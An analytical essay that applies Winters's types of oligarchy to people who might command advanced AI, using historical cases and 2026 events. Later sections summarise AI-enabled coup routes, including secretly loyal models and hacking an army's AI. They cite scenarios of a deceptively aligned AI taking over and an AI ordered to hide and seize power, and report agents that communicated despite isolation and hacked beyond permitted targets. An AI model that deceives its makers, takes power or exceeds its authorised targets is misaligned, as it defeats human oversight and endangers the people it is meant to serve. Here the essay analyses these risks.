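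The senators kept their estates and most of their offices, but they could no longer march on Rome. Few could refuse. In 43 BCE Augustus and two allies had posted their own list of men whom anyone could kill, and the civil wars had destroyed many of the others who might have resisted. For almost a century the survivors were safe from one another, but not from the emperor. Augustus was careful with senators' property, but he could not make his successors do the same. Pliny the Elder writes that six men owned half of the Roman province of Africa when the emperor Nero put them to death.

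### Warlords who installed a president

Suharto, Marcos and Augustus each controlled an army when they disarmed or overpowered the oligarchs. Georgia and Tajikistan both fell into civil war after the Soviet Union broke up, and in each country warlords installed a ruler who had no army, then lost out to him. The political scientist Jesse Driscoll studied both cases in *Warlord Politics After the Post-Soviet Wars* (2014), a manuscript of the book he published the next year.

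In Georgia, the militia leaders Tengiz Kitovani and Jaba Ioseliani helped drive out the elected president and, in 1992, brought back Eduard Shevardnadze, a former Soviet foreign minister. Kitovani supposedly warned that within five years they would be "dogs on a leash or jailed", though Driscoll thinks the quotation is almost certainly apocryphal. In Tajikistan, Sangak Safarov, who had served 23 years in prison for murder, put forward Emomali Rahmonov, a little-known official from his own district.

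The warlords needed a respectable president because foreign governments would not recognize or give aid to a gang leader. In Driscoll's model, each warlord first chooses whether to fight for the capital or join the others in installing a president. If enough of them join, foreign recognition makes the state richer. The president then chooses just enough warlords to hold the capital and pays each only what that warlord could expect to gain from attempting a coup. The other warlords who installed him get nothing.

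In an invented example, ten warlords would each get 5 from continued war. With a president in place, the state is worth 300, and a coup has a 10 per cent chance of success and costs 5. A coup's expected gain is therefore 25, so the president must pay 25 to each warlord he keeps.

| Warlords the president needs | Value of staying out | Warlords who join | Chance that a joiner gets paid | What the president keeps |
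|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 60% | 150 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 30% | 225 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 43% | 225 |

In the second row, a warlord should join even though he will probably get nothing, because a 30 per cent chance of 25 is worth more than the 5 he would get from war. This is a different answer to the commitment problem, since warlords need only believe that the gamble is better than fighting on, not that the president will reward all of them. In the third row, some warlords can do better outside, as commanders in the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia could because Russian forces protected them. In the model, war can also continue even when all the warlords would gain from having a president, because none of them benefits from supporting one alone.

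The first governments largely fit the model. Two of the four members of Georgia's ruling council led militias. In Tajikistan, five of the eleven members of Rahmonov's first cabinet, counting two unofficial ones, commanded at least 30 armed men. These leaders moved their followers into the police and army but kept control of them. The number of militias then rose in both capitals, because young men with guns hoped to fight their way into the winning coalition before it closed to newcomers.

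Both presidents soon got rid of some of the men who had installed them. Shevardnadze survived a car bomb in August 1995, and most people blamed Ioseliani and the security minister. Ioseliani's own followers in the interior ministry rushed to arrest him, and he and Kitovani were in prison by the end of the year. Safarov died in a shoot-out in 1993. Rahmonov won a presidential election in 1994, in which a newly merged southern district gave him 99.5 per cent of its votes, and promoted men from his own region. Russia accepted the result and sent money for government salaries. Two commanders from Rahmonov's first cabinet, Yakub Salimov and Ghaffor Mirzoyev, later went to prison, Mirzoyev for life.

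These famous cases might be unusual, so Driscoll also collected data on less prominent commanders. *Ninety-Seven Anonymous Warlords* (2015), an appendix to the book, describes 97 Tajiks who could each call on at least 25 men outside the official hierarchy. *Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars?* (Driscoll 2012) uses data on which commanders entered the state and which ones the government purged between 1992 and 2006. Driscoll built no matching list for Georgia, and he left out criminals who never entered politics. The data are therefore little help in judging whether a gang leader would have done better to stay out of politics altogether.

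Driscoll finds that hardly any warlord surrendered his weapons. Most losing militias dissolved when their members, who could leave or change commanders within days, saw that their leader would never get them a government job. An armed oligarch whose men serve for future rewards can therefore lose his army without being defeated in battle. In Driscoll's interviews, 43 per cent of former militia members said they had quit because they feared for their lives. Those who had joined after the main fighting had about eleven times the odds of quitting that the others had, after controlling for factors such as their reasons for joining. This comparison covers only about 120 survivors who were willing to talk, so the direction of the difference matters more than its exact size.

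### From a ruler's word to a legal right

The presidents in Driscoll's study replaced many warlords with one patron, on whom everyone else depended. Winters says a civil oligarchy differs from this in four ways. The oligarchs are fully disarmed, they do not rule, only the state uses force to defend their fortunes, and bureaucratic institutions run the state impersonally. He calls the exchange of arms for legal property rights, which took centuries, the most important transformation in the history of oligarchy.

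Suppose a neighbour occupies one of an oligarch's fields. If the oligarch has only a claim to the field, he must gather his men or persuade a ruler to take his side. If he has a legal right to it, he can show a judge his title. The judge need not know or like him, and the police must enforce the judgement whether or not the ruler favours him. He can also use the right against an official who takes the field, which an Indonesian oligarch could never have done against Suharto.

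The exchange of arms for protection was often not fully voluntary. In 1626 the French crown ordered the demolition of fortresses not needed to defend the frontier, and between 1648 and 1653 it defeated a series of revolts in which great nobles led armies. The nobles received pensions, military posts and tax privileges, but by then they had little choice. An oligarch who has already lost may accept a doubtful promise of protection because he cannot get a better one.

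The state still has all the weapons, so the commitment problem remains. Its promise not to seize property is more believable than a strongman's, partly because a seizure takes more people. Suharto could ruin a businessman without consulting anyone, but a minister who wants somebody's factory needs a law or a court order, and officials willing to carry it out, most of whom would gain nothing from the theft. Written law also makes it easier for other owners to tell when the government has broken its promise. Unlike an ageing strongman, a state will need taxes and loans long after its present ministers have gone, so their successors have reason to keep its reputation intact.

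In 1672 Charles II of England stopped repaying the bankers who had lent him money. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxes and guaranteed the loans, and many members had friends or relatives among the lenders. Lenders trusted the state with far more money, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. In 1989 the economists North and Weingast credited this to the new limits on the king. The economic historian Gregory Clark later found no change around 1688 in the returns on land and other private investments, which suggests that private property was already fairly safe. If he is right, the limits on the king mattered mostly to those who lent to him.

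According to Koppelman's *Winters on Oligarchy*, Winters thinks even a civil oligarchy will collapse if it fails to protect the property of the rich. In an essay for The American Interest, Winters says that wealthy people hire private forces again whenever a modern state fails to protect their property. Colombia is consistent with this claim. In the 1980s and 1990s, ranchers and drug traffickers there paid private armies to fight guerrillas who kidnapped landowners and extorted money from them. But the Colombian countryside had never had a strong, impersonal state, so the case does not show how oligarchs would behave if an established civil oligarchy began to fail.

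### The United States and the fight over taxes

Once the law protects their property, oligarchs can use almost all their political resources to defend their income. Winters's main example is the American income tax. In 1894 Congress passed an income tax on only about the richest 0.1 per cent of the population. Their lawyers challenged it, and the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four. After a constitutional amendment in 1913, Congress taxed incomes again, and the top rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918.

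Winters says the richest Americans responded with a tax strike. By 1921, people with incomes above $1 million were filing tax returns at a tenth of the 1916 rate. Filing by the merely well-off rose by 32 per cent between 1916 and 1925. Congress cut taxes on the rich in 1921, 1924 and 1926, the top rate fell to 25 per cent, and the rich began to file again. Some of the missing returns reflect lower taxable incomes rather than defiance, because filing reached its low point in 1921 during a severe recession, and rich people could also put money into tax-exempt bonds. But Winters points out that the wealthier the group, the further filing fell. One congressman complained that the government had collected as much from the rich at 10 per cent in 1916 as at 65 per cent in 1921.

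The Depression and the Second World War reversed the victory. The top income tax rate reached 94 per cent in 1944 and stayed above 90 until 1964. Rich Americans lost this expensive fight for decades without returning to arms, which is probably the best evidence that civil oligarchy works as Winters describes. In practice, most of them paid much less than the top rate, and the state taxed their income while leaving their existing fortunes largely safe.

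From the 1960s and 1970s, American oligarchs paid for a permanent "income defense industry" of lawyers, accountants and lobbyists. A client could pay $300,000 to $3 million for a letter from lawyers arguing that his tax shelter was legal, which made it costly for the government to challenge him. By Winters's figures, oligarchs paid an average of about 55 per cent of their income in tax in the 1970s. In 2007 the 400 highest earners paid 16.5 per cent, less than half the top published rate of 35 per cent. His *Oligarchy in the U.S.A.* quotes a 2005 report in which Citigroup warned its rich clients that higher taxes on dividends, capital gains and inheritances threatened them.

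Winters returns to this industry in his book *The Blind Spot* (2026). According to Prospect, the industry's methods are complexity, secrecy and placing its own tax lawyers in government. It now favours the "large partnership", a web of private agreements that gives its owners a 99.95 per cent chance of defeating an investigation by the Internal Revenue Service. Winters also describes how in 1973 an investigator obtained the client list of a Bahamas bank where prominent Americans hid money. The new head of the IRS cut its intelligence budget, turned on the agents responsible, and within four years had stopped all but one of 483 criminal tax cases against oligarchs.

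He now makes a stronger claim about democracies than he did in 2011, arguing that they fail to reduce inequality "by design". In a PBS interview, *How Oligarchs Dominate Our Democracies* (2026), he says that the framers of the US Constitution met during a debt crisis, when states were giving farmers relief at their creditors' expense. They let voters choose the House of Representatives, then added a Senate that voters did not elect, a presidential veto and a Supreme Court, each of which could block a threat to wealth. Rich backers still filter the candidates, who need their support about two years before anyone votes. He told Democracy Now! that earlier societies maintained great inequality by force and fear, whereas citizens now take part in it, which he calls "participatory inequality".

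Winters's own earlier figures are evidence against the idea that the constitution's design settles the outcome. Between 1920 and 1970 the average income of working-class Americans tripled, while the very richest ended the period with roughly the incomes they had started with. The constitution was much the same then as it is now. The 1913 amendments, which allowed the income tax and gave voters the right to elect senators, are still in force. Money, organisation and crises therefore seem to matter at least as much as the constitution.

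Winters told PBS that ordinary citizens cheat on about 1 per cent of their taxes and oligarchs on 55 per cent, but these numbers match IRS estimates for types of income rather than types of people. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1 per cent of wages from which employers withhold tax, and about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports to it. Small shopkeepers, farmers and landlords earn much of the second kind of income. Winters also put total unpaid tax at $1 trillion a year, whereas the IRS estimated $696 billion for 2022. The rich do have better ways to hide income, but these figures do not show how much of the unpaid tax they owe.

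Winters's argument about secrecy is better supported. In 2021 Congress required companies to disclose who really owned them, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted 99.9 per cent of them. Winters uses this to show how oligarchs win without changing a law. He also says that, despite their welfare programmes, Norway and Sweden have wealth as concentrated as in the United States because they tax the many rather than the wealthy few.

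### Singapore

Democracy may still have made the American state's promise to owners believable. Singapore, which one party has governed since 1959, is a test of this idea because Winters cites it as an example of secure property without democracy.

Some of the best evidence that owners believe Singapore's promise comes from Indonesia. Winters reports that in 2010 about 43,000 Indonesians with at least $1 million in financial assets held $177 billion, $93 billion of it in Singapore. Many of them had seen Suharto's protection fail, and they had no vote in Singapore. Singapore was close, had low taxes, and was a good place to hide money from the Indonesian tax office. But these advantages would not have attracted them if they had expected its government to take the money.

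Singapore has also kept its promise through changes of leader. Lee Kuan Yew stepped down as prime minister in 1990, and three others, including his son, have since held the office. None of these successions frightened investors as the prospect of Suharto's children did. Courts and officials kept applying the same rules, so owners had less reason to care who led next.

The government had another reason to treat owners well, since it depended heavily on foreign companies and banks that could leave. Its treatment of land suggests that this mattered, because owners did much worse with property they could not move abroad. A 1966 law let the state buy land compulsorily, often for far less than the market price until the government changed the rules in 2007. The state's share of the land grew from 44 per cent in 1960 to 76 per cent in 1985. Officials used it for public housing and industry, not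 to enrich themselves, and the law applied to all landowners alike. Impersonal courts protected owners against officials who acted outside the law, but not against a law that set a low price.

Protection in Singapore was also weaker for owners who opposed the government. In 1997 Tang Liang Hong, a successful lawyer, stood for parliament with an opposition party. The prime minister and several colleagues sued him for defamation. Tang left the country, a court froze his assets worldwide, and judges later ordered him to pay millions of dollars in damages. This arrangement suits an oligarch who wants only to keep his fortune, since he loses little by staying out of politics, but it is much riskier for one who also wants power.

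## Which type a few rulers commanding AI would resemble

Several heads of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are among the richest people in the world, but none of them can give orders to soldiers or police. When a rival copies their designs or a tax office asks for too much, they hire lawyers. By Winters's definitions, they live in a civil oligarchy, because they are disarmed and an impersonal state protects their property under law. Some heads of AI companies are not oligarchs. Sundar Pichai runs Google on behalf of its owners, so he is more like a pension fund manager than like Elon Musk, whose fortune is his own.

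Armies also want what these companies make. In 2026 the US government and one of the companies disputed who decides what military AI may do, and the case tests how far the law protects such an owner.

### A company that refused the army's terms

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the US military in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026, which let the department forbid its contractors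 to use Anthropic's products in their work for it. He relied on two laws at once, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, permanently blocked one designation. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the department had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an adversary, whereas the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority therefore did not ask whether Anthropic meant any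 harm. It also excused the department for skipping the procedure the law requires before a ban.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

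A warring oligarch would have answered Hegseth with force, and one of Suharto's tycoons would have looked for somebody close to the president to help. Anthropic went to court, won once and lost once, and kept its restrictions. It lost a customer and some of that customer's contractors. On 19 November it first sold shares to the public, at a price that valued it at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker. Investors are unlikely to have paid that much for a company they expected the government to seize. The next day Emil Michael, the department's head of research, said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk.

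The company's refusal let it block some uses of force but not order any. Like a landowner whose militia captain refuses orders, the administration looked for a replacement. It turned to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, although the military kept using Claude during the war with Iran.

The appeals court's reasoning also bears on whom an AI system obeys after its maker has sold it. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude after delivery. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, which Anthropic later fixed. On this view, a maker keeps some influence over how its system behaves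 after the sale, even if it cannot direct the system.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Pichai, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

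Trump's "super intelligence" accord, which six AI chief executives signed, is an industry's promise to regulate itself inside a civil oligarchy. The government kept all its powers over the companies, including the power to write the same rules into law. The signatories look a little like a ruling oligarchy because they are a few powerful people who met to set rules for themselves. But they have no armed force to pool and cannot punish anyone who ignores their standards, whereas the bosses on the Mafia's Commission could settle a dispute between two families and have a boss killed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* adds that it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting without signing.

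Trump also said he was considering a committee of about ten people to oversee AI, but he did not say who would sit on it or how it would work. If he could appoint and dismiss its members at will, the companies would depend on his favour more than they do now.

### Whether protection is becoming personal

Some scholars think that American government already works this way. In an August 2025 report for the Toda Peace Institute, the political scientist Wolfgang Merkel suggests that Trump's rule is closer to what the sociologist Max Weber called patrimonial or "sultanistic" rule than to plutocracy or a kind of fascism. Weber meant that a ruler treats the state as his own household and governs at his personal discretion. Winters uses "sultanistic" for a type of oligarchy defined by who protects the fortunes of the rich. A president could run his administration like a royal court while judges went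 on protecting property, so even if Merkel is right, the United States would not necessarily be a sultanistic oligarchy in Winters's sense.

The Anthropic case has features of both. Punishing one company as an example to others fits Winters's description of strongmen, and Trump boasted that he had "fired" Anthropic "like dogs". Yet Lin stopped half of the punishment. The appeals court gave the ruler more discretion by resolving doubts about the law in the government's favour on grounds of national security. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a transport company that refused to send its staff into a war zone could now be a supply chain risk. The firm advises contractors, so it has a professional interest in finding dangers, but its question follows from the ruling.

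The economist Paul Krugman thinks the influence runs the other way, from the rich to the government. In *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing* (2026), he describes much of federal policy as government by billionaires, who accounted for almost 20 per cent of campaign spending in 2024, though he grants that some policy reflects Trump's whims. Rich people who can buy policy are not at a strongman's mercy. In 2026 the law still protected most American fortunes from the president, but it gave companies less protection in their sales to the military.

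### The argument for a warring oligarchy

Soon after Hegseth's decision, the economics writer Noah Smith imagined what would happen if the companies kept control of much stronger AI. In his essay, which Asia Times republished, Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI each own a superintelligence, a system far better than any human at every mental task. In his scenario, the world would belong to "a small set of warlords", and every government, including those of the United States and China, would be subordinate to them.

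In Winters's terms, a few rulers commanding AI would be a warring oligarchy if each had a force of AI systems that obeyed him personally, none could overpower the rest, and no state or other authority could compel any of them. They would then be armed and defend their holdings separately, with nobody above them, like the lords of early medieval Europe. They might still be at peace most of the time.

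The rulers would resemble a different type if the assumptions changed. If they had a single AI system that they could use only together, they would form a ruling oligarchy. If one ruler got far enough ahead to overpower the others, he could become the strongman of a sultanistic oligarchy. If courts and police could still enforce judgements against all of them, they would remain in a civil oligarchy, however rich they became.

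Writers who call the future "neo-feudal" usually don't mean the warring type, though the term suggests it. *A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, divides a future society into 1 per cent who own the AI infrastructure, 5 per cent around them, and 94 per cent who depend on them. It compares computing infrastructure with land before the Industrial Revolution, when whoever controlled the land captured the wealth. Because machines would do the work and the policing, the 94 per cent could neither strike nor win soldiers over to a revolution.

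This theory concerns the threat from below and does not establish how the owners would treat one another. The preprint predicts that the state will become subordinate to the owners, fuse with them, or give way to "direct coordination" among them. Owners who coordinated directly would be a ruling oligarchy, while a state fused with its owners could be a ruling oligarchy or a strongman's government. The preprint also calls the arrangement unusually stable, but its reasons concern revolts. Feudal Europe was also fairly stable against peasant revolts, yet its lords fought one another for centuries.

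### Whether the systems would obey

The claim that AI could arm a person rests on the idea that machines, unlike soldiers, would not refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. In mature democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. A ruler who replaced soldiers with robots and drones could use force without anyone's agreement.

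He would then be more fully armed than any historical oligarch. The medieval lord needed his horsemen, and the Tajik commanders lost their militias when young men decided to go home. However, AI systems would have to be good enough to replace people in fighting and in much of the work behind it, and Forethought says explicitly that its argument concerns systems far more advanced than those of 2025.

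The weaker part of the claim is that the AI would obey, and events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt it. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing organisation METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity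 tests* (July 2026).

These agents had instructions to hack something and went beyond the permitted targets, so the cases differ from a soldier refusing orders. An army that exceeds its orders may be as dangerous to a warlord as one that refuses them, because it could attack a neighbour with whom he has a truce and start a war he never ordered. The power to order force is worth much less to a ruler who cannot also stop it. The companies may well fix such faults, and a powerful buyer would insist on this before trusting his life to the product.

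Reliable systems might still refuse some orders. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and to reject requests that could help a coup. An owner of such systems could defend his house but not seize his neighbour's factory, much as a magnate's bodyguards today can use force only where the state allows it. It is hard to decide what the systems should do when authorities disagree about the law. Forethought imagines a military that trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

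A ruler therefore gets the army that the argument requires only if his systems will follow his illegal orders and have no aims of their own that they would pursue against him. In AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the leading system only appears to share its makers' aims. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, the AI kills everyone. That outcome fits no type of oligarchy, because the supposed oligarchs were never in command.

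### Several rulers or one

Smith describes three or more warlords of roughly equal strength. Forethought gives reasons to expect fewer rulers commanding AI. The cost of developing the most advanced models keeps rising, and Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. Governments may merge rival projects for security. The first company whose AI systems can do AI research may also pull away from the others.

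In AI 2027 the pull toward a single leader is very strong. By September 2027 its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, has 300,000 copies of a model doing research at about 50 times human speed, and makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. A rival one month behind would be about four years behind at the old pace. Yet in early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, found several companies competing closely for the lead, so its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from three American companies only a month apart.

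A month's gap can therefore mean near equality or a great difference in strength, depending on how fast AI improves itself. Its effect also depends on how well better software turns into victories, because a ruler with better designs still has to build the weapons. This is decisiveness in Hirshleifer's model, and if it is high, the warring oligarchy ends with one winner.

A government could also turn several contenders into a single leader without any of them attacking another. In AI 2027, the White House draws up a plan to take the data centres of the companies that have fallen behind and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, while its main Chinese rival would have 10 per cent. In Jordan's game, where wealth decides every fight, no coalition can rob someone who holds half the wealth.

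It is unclear whether the winner would preside over a sultanistic oligarchy. Suharto protected other people's fortunes because he wanted the income and support they brought him. A single ruler whose machines did all the work might have no use for other rich people. Forethought thinks a coup leader could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI. If he also took their property, there would be no other oligarchs left to protect.

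### Whether a state could still compel them

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Smith quotes, argues that no government would let a private company build a power that rivals the government's own army. If AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, he says, Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Smith agrees and sees no third option.

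By November 2026 neither of these things had happened. Anthropic still refused the military's terms, the government still refused to buy on Anthropic's, and both were arguing in court. Smith had expected a deal. But Thompson's prediction is about AI that can match an army, which Claude could not, so eight months of lawsuits don't refute it. They do show that a state can tolerate a disobedient AI company while the company is weaker than the state and has competitors who will do the work.

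The same superiority makes it hard to see how company heads would escape the state. Data centres are large, fixed buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity, so they are hard to hide. If a judge orders a company to hand one over, police can enter it. To resist, the owner would need to acquire physical force before the government noticed. Clay County's families had guns before the state was strong enough to disarm them, whereas an AI company would have to arm itself under a state that was already strong.

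Taking over the state's army is easier than building a private one. Rome's oligarchs destroyed the Republic with legions they had taken over from it, and China's warlords took over the army of the fallen president. People in command of military AI could do the same with less trouble if the machines already obeyed them.

Smith's warlords would also have to end up more powerful than every state, but the argument is strongest when the rulers are heads of state. No one has authority over the United States and China the way a president or a court has authority over companies within the United States. If a few countries came under people whose AI systems obeyed them personally, those people would be armed and separate, and no superior could compel them. They would be in much the same position as Europe's early modern monarchs, except that their armies could not change sides. Forethought warns,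 however, that rapid progress might let one country dominate all the others, which would leave one ruler rather than several.

Law might also survive because governments work to keep it. Rodriguez and Cox present AI 2040: Plan A, in which the AI 2027 team describes what it thinks should happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and check each other's compliance, and people spread the power of the technology widely before superintelligence arrives in 2040. Because this is a proposal in story form, it shows what its writers hope for but is not evidence that the two governments would sign such an agreement.

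### Who would rule after an AI-enabled coup

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI. A head of state could have the army's systems built to put his orders above the law. An executive could make his company's models secretly loyal to him and sell them to the military. Someone far better at hacking than everyone else could take over the machines an army had already deployed. Or a company could use automated factories to build its own army before anyone reacted. Only the last could work if the state hadn't already automated its forces.

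The report illustrates the routes with invented stories. In one, the government tries to break up a company that has automated its whole workforce, and the chief executive has his robots make thousands of small drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. In another, only the president and a few other senior officials have access to the best hacking tools. The president uses the tools to disable part of the military's AI, imposes martial law with the remaining AI, and dissolves the legislature.

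The coup does not have to defeat the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because other units did not intervene. AI could also help human soldiers carry out a coup. Forethought imagines officers hacking the AI adviser that most of the military relies on, so that it tells everyone the coup has already succeeded.

AI 2027 describes a more orderly concentration of power. In its happier ending, the government combines the leading projects, brings in outside researchers and solves the problem of AI not sharing its makers' aims. The resulting superintelligence is loyal to an Oversight Committee of senior company leaders and government officials. The types below come from asking the same questions about each scenario.

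| Scenario | Whom the AI force obeys | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought: the army's systems obey the head of state | One person | Sultanistic, if he protects other fortunes |
| Forethought: models are secretly loyal to a company head | One person | Sultanistic, if he protects other fortunes |
| Forethought: a small group hacks the army's machines | The group | Ruling, if they govern jointly |
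| Forethought: a company builds its own drones | One person | Sultanistic, if he protects other fortunes |
| AI Futures Project: three companies a month apart | Each company's head, if he keeps control | Warring, if no state can compel them |
| AI 2027, happier ending | The Oversight Committee | Ruling, if the members are oligarchs |
| AI 2027, darker ending | Nobody | None |

Most of the routes to power would not produce a warring oligarchy, because someone who seizes a whole state rules it alone. Several armed rulers would remain only if different people carried out coups in different countries, or if a coup captured only part of a country's forces.

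The committee comes closest to Venice, since its members share one force and none has his own army. But the committee's type depends on whose instructions the system accepts. If it obeys only decisions of the whole committee, an outvoted member can do nothing. If it also takes orders from individual members, they are as dangerous to one another as Roman senators with legions. If it obeys the chairman over everyone else, the committee is a strongman's council.

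### Office, ownership and computing power

Many of the people in these scenarios are presidents, generals and officials, whom Winters would class as elites. A president who commands AI because the constitution makes him commander-in-chief owes that power to his office. When his term ends, command of the AI should pass to the next president.

Much therefore depends on whether engineers make the systems obey an office or a particular person. If the systems obey the office, its holder is like a general who may use troops only under orders. If they obey him personally, he would be armed even after leaving office, as Caesar was because his legions stayed loyal to him. To be an oligarch he would also need a great fortune, but Suharto's career suggests that a ruler with an army can acquire one quickly.

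For company heads, the question is instead whether computing power counts as wealth. Winters defines oligarchs by their control of "material resources", and chips, buildings and power stations are plainly material. An owner can sell them, and a government can confiscate them. But chips age much faster than land, so their owner must keep buying new ones. In the scenario AI 2027, a single company in Taiwan makes more than 80 per cent of America's chips.

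A trained AI model is less like land, because a thief can copy the file while its owner keeps the original. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, but China's research still moves at only half the American pace, mostly because China lacks chips. If that is realistic, chips are a better measure of an AI fortune than models are. Icelandic lawmakers faced a similar question about chieftaincies, which owners could buy and sell. They exempted them from the tithe because they considered them power rather than wealth.

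A chief executive may control an enormous amount of computing power and own very little of it. If his board can dismiss him, he is a manager. Forethought fears that executives could demand unmonitored access to the strongest models, direct more of the company's machines to their own projects, and replace employees who might object. An executive who could use the machines to stay in charge, whatever the board decided, would personally control them. He would then fit Winters's definition of an oligarch, even though the shareholders would still be the legal owners.

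Mietzner's complaint about the case of the Indonesian politician Akbar Tandjung, whom Winters kept reclassifying, also applies here. If everyone with access to great resources counted as an oligarch, many managers in the AI industry would qualify. The narrower test is whether someone can use the resources to defend himself without another person's consent. As of 2026, no head of a major AI company had been shown to pass it.

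Classifying these rulers is most useful for predicting what they would want. Winters's oligarchs gave up their arms when a state offered reliable protection for their property. A company head who had gained great power without planning to might accept the same bargain. Someone who had seized power in a coup would probably refuse it, because the law already protected his property before he broke it.

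## Which restraints would still hold among rulers commanding AI

Several rulers who each commanded an AI army, with no state above them, might still leave one another alone for decades, as armed oligarchs often have. But the restraints on those oligarchs depended largely on other people. A lord had to worry that his soldiers might desert or his farmers stop planting, and he had to consider relatives at his rival's court. A ruler whose machines fight, govern and work has fewer of these worries.

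### Who strikes first

Rulers in weak African states seem most willing to share power with a rival when each side could retake the capital after losing it. A ruler with an AI army may not be able to fight back after a defeat, because the army depends on a few data centres and factories. An attacker who destroyed them, or took over the software, would leave his rival without an army.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, fears that this kind of world would end in an attack. His *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) assumes that engineers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. He expects the people who run AI projects to want systems that follow their orders, partly because obedience looks easier to build than good values. The first to own artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do nearly all the mental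 work humans can) will probably not stop others from getting it, since hacking rival projects and watching for new ones could fail or set off a nuclear war. As the number of owners grows, he thinks, one of them will sooner or later tell his AI to hide, improve itself and take over. It could build factories underground, or even away from Earth, and return with weapons nobody else had.

Herd compares the owners' position to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, though all would be better off cooperating. Neighbours without a state can sometimes keep the peace because a raider has to go on living beside a victim who may retaliate. That restraint fails if the first attack is decisive, because the victim can no longer retaliate.

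Herd grants that the nuclear standoff is fairly similar and that the world, with only nine nuclear powers, has survived it so far. He concludes that a handful of AI owners might survive too, but not indefinitely. One of his readers drew a more hopeful lesson from nuclear weapons, arguing that adding owners strengthens deterrence because everyone else has a reason to unite against an aggressor, as the bystander did among the four lords.

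Which of them is right depends partly on whether the owners' defences would fail together. In this invented example, an owner's share of a peaceful world is worth 100 to him, and sole control is worth 200. Each rival has a 5 per cent chance of attacking first, in which case he would lose everything. If he attacks, he has to disable all the others at once, because any survivor would destroy him. He has a 70 per cent chance of disabling each rival if their defences are separate, and a 40 per cent chance of finding one flaw that disables them all if they share software.

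| Owners | Value of waiting | Value of attacking: separate defences | Value of attacking: shared software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 140 | 80 |
| 4 | 86 | 69 | 80 |
| 6 | 77 | 34 | 80 |
| 20 | 38 | 0 | 80 |

With separate defences, two owners have reason to attack each other, but four or more do not. With shared software, up to five owners keep the peace, but six do not. The example also overstates how stable peace would be, because the 5 per cent would not stay fixed. An owner who realised that his rivals were making the same calculation would expect an attack sooner.

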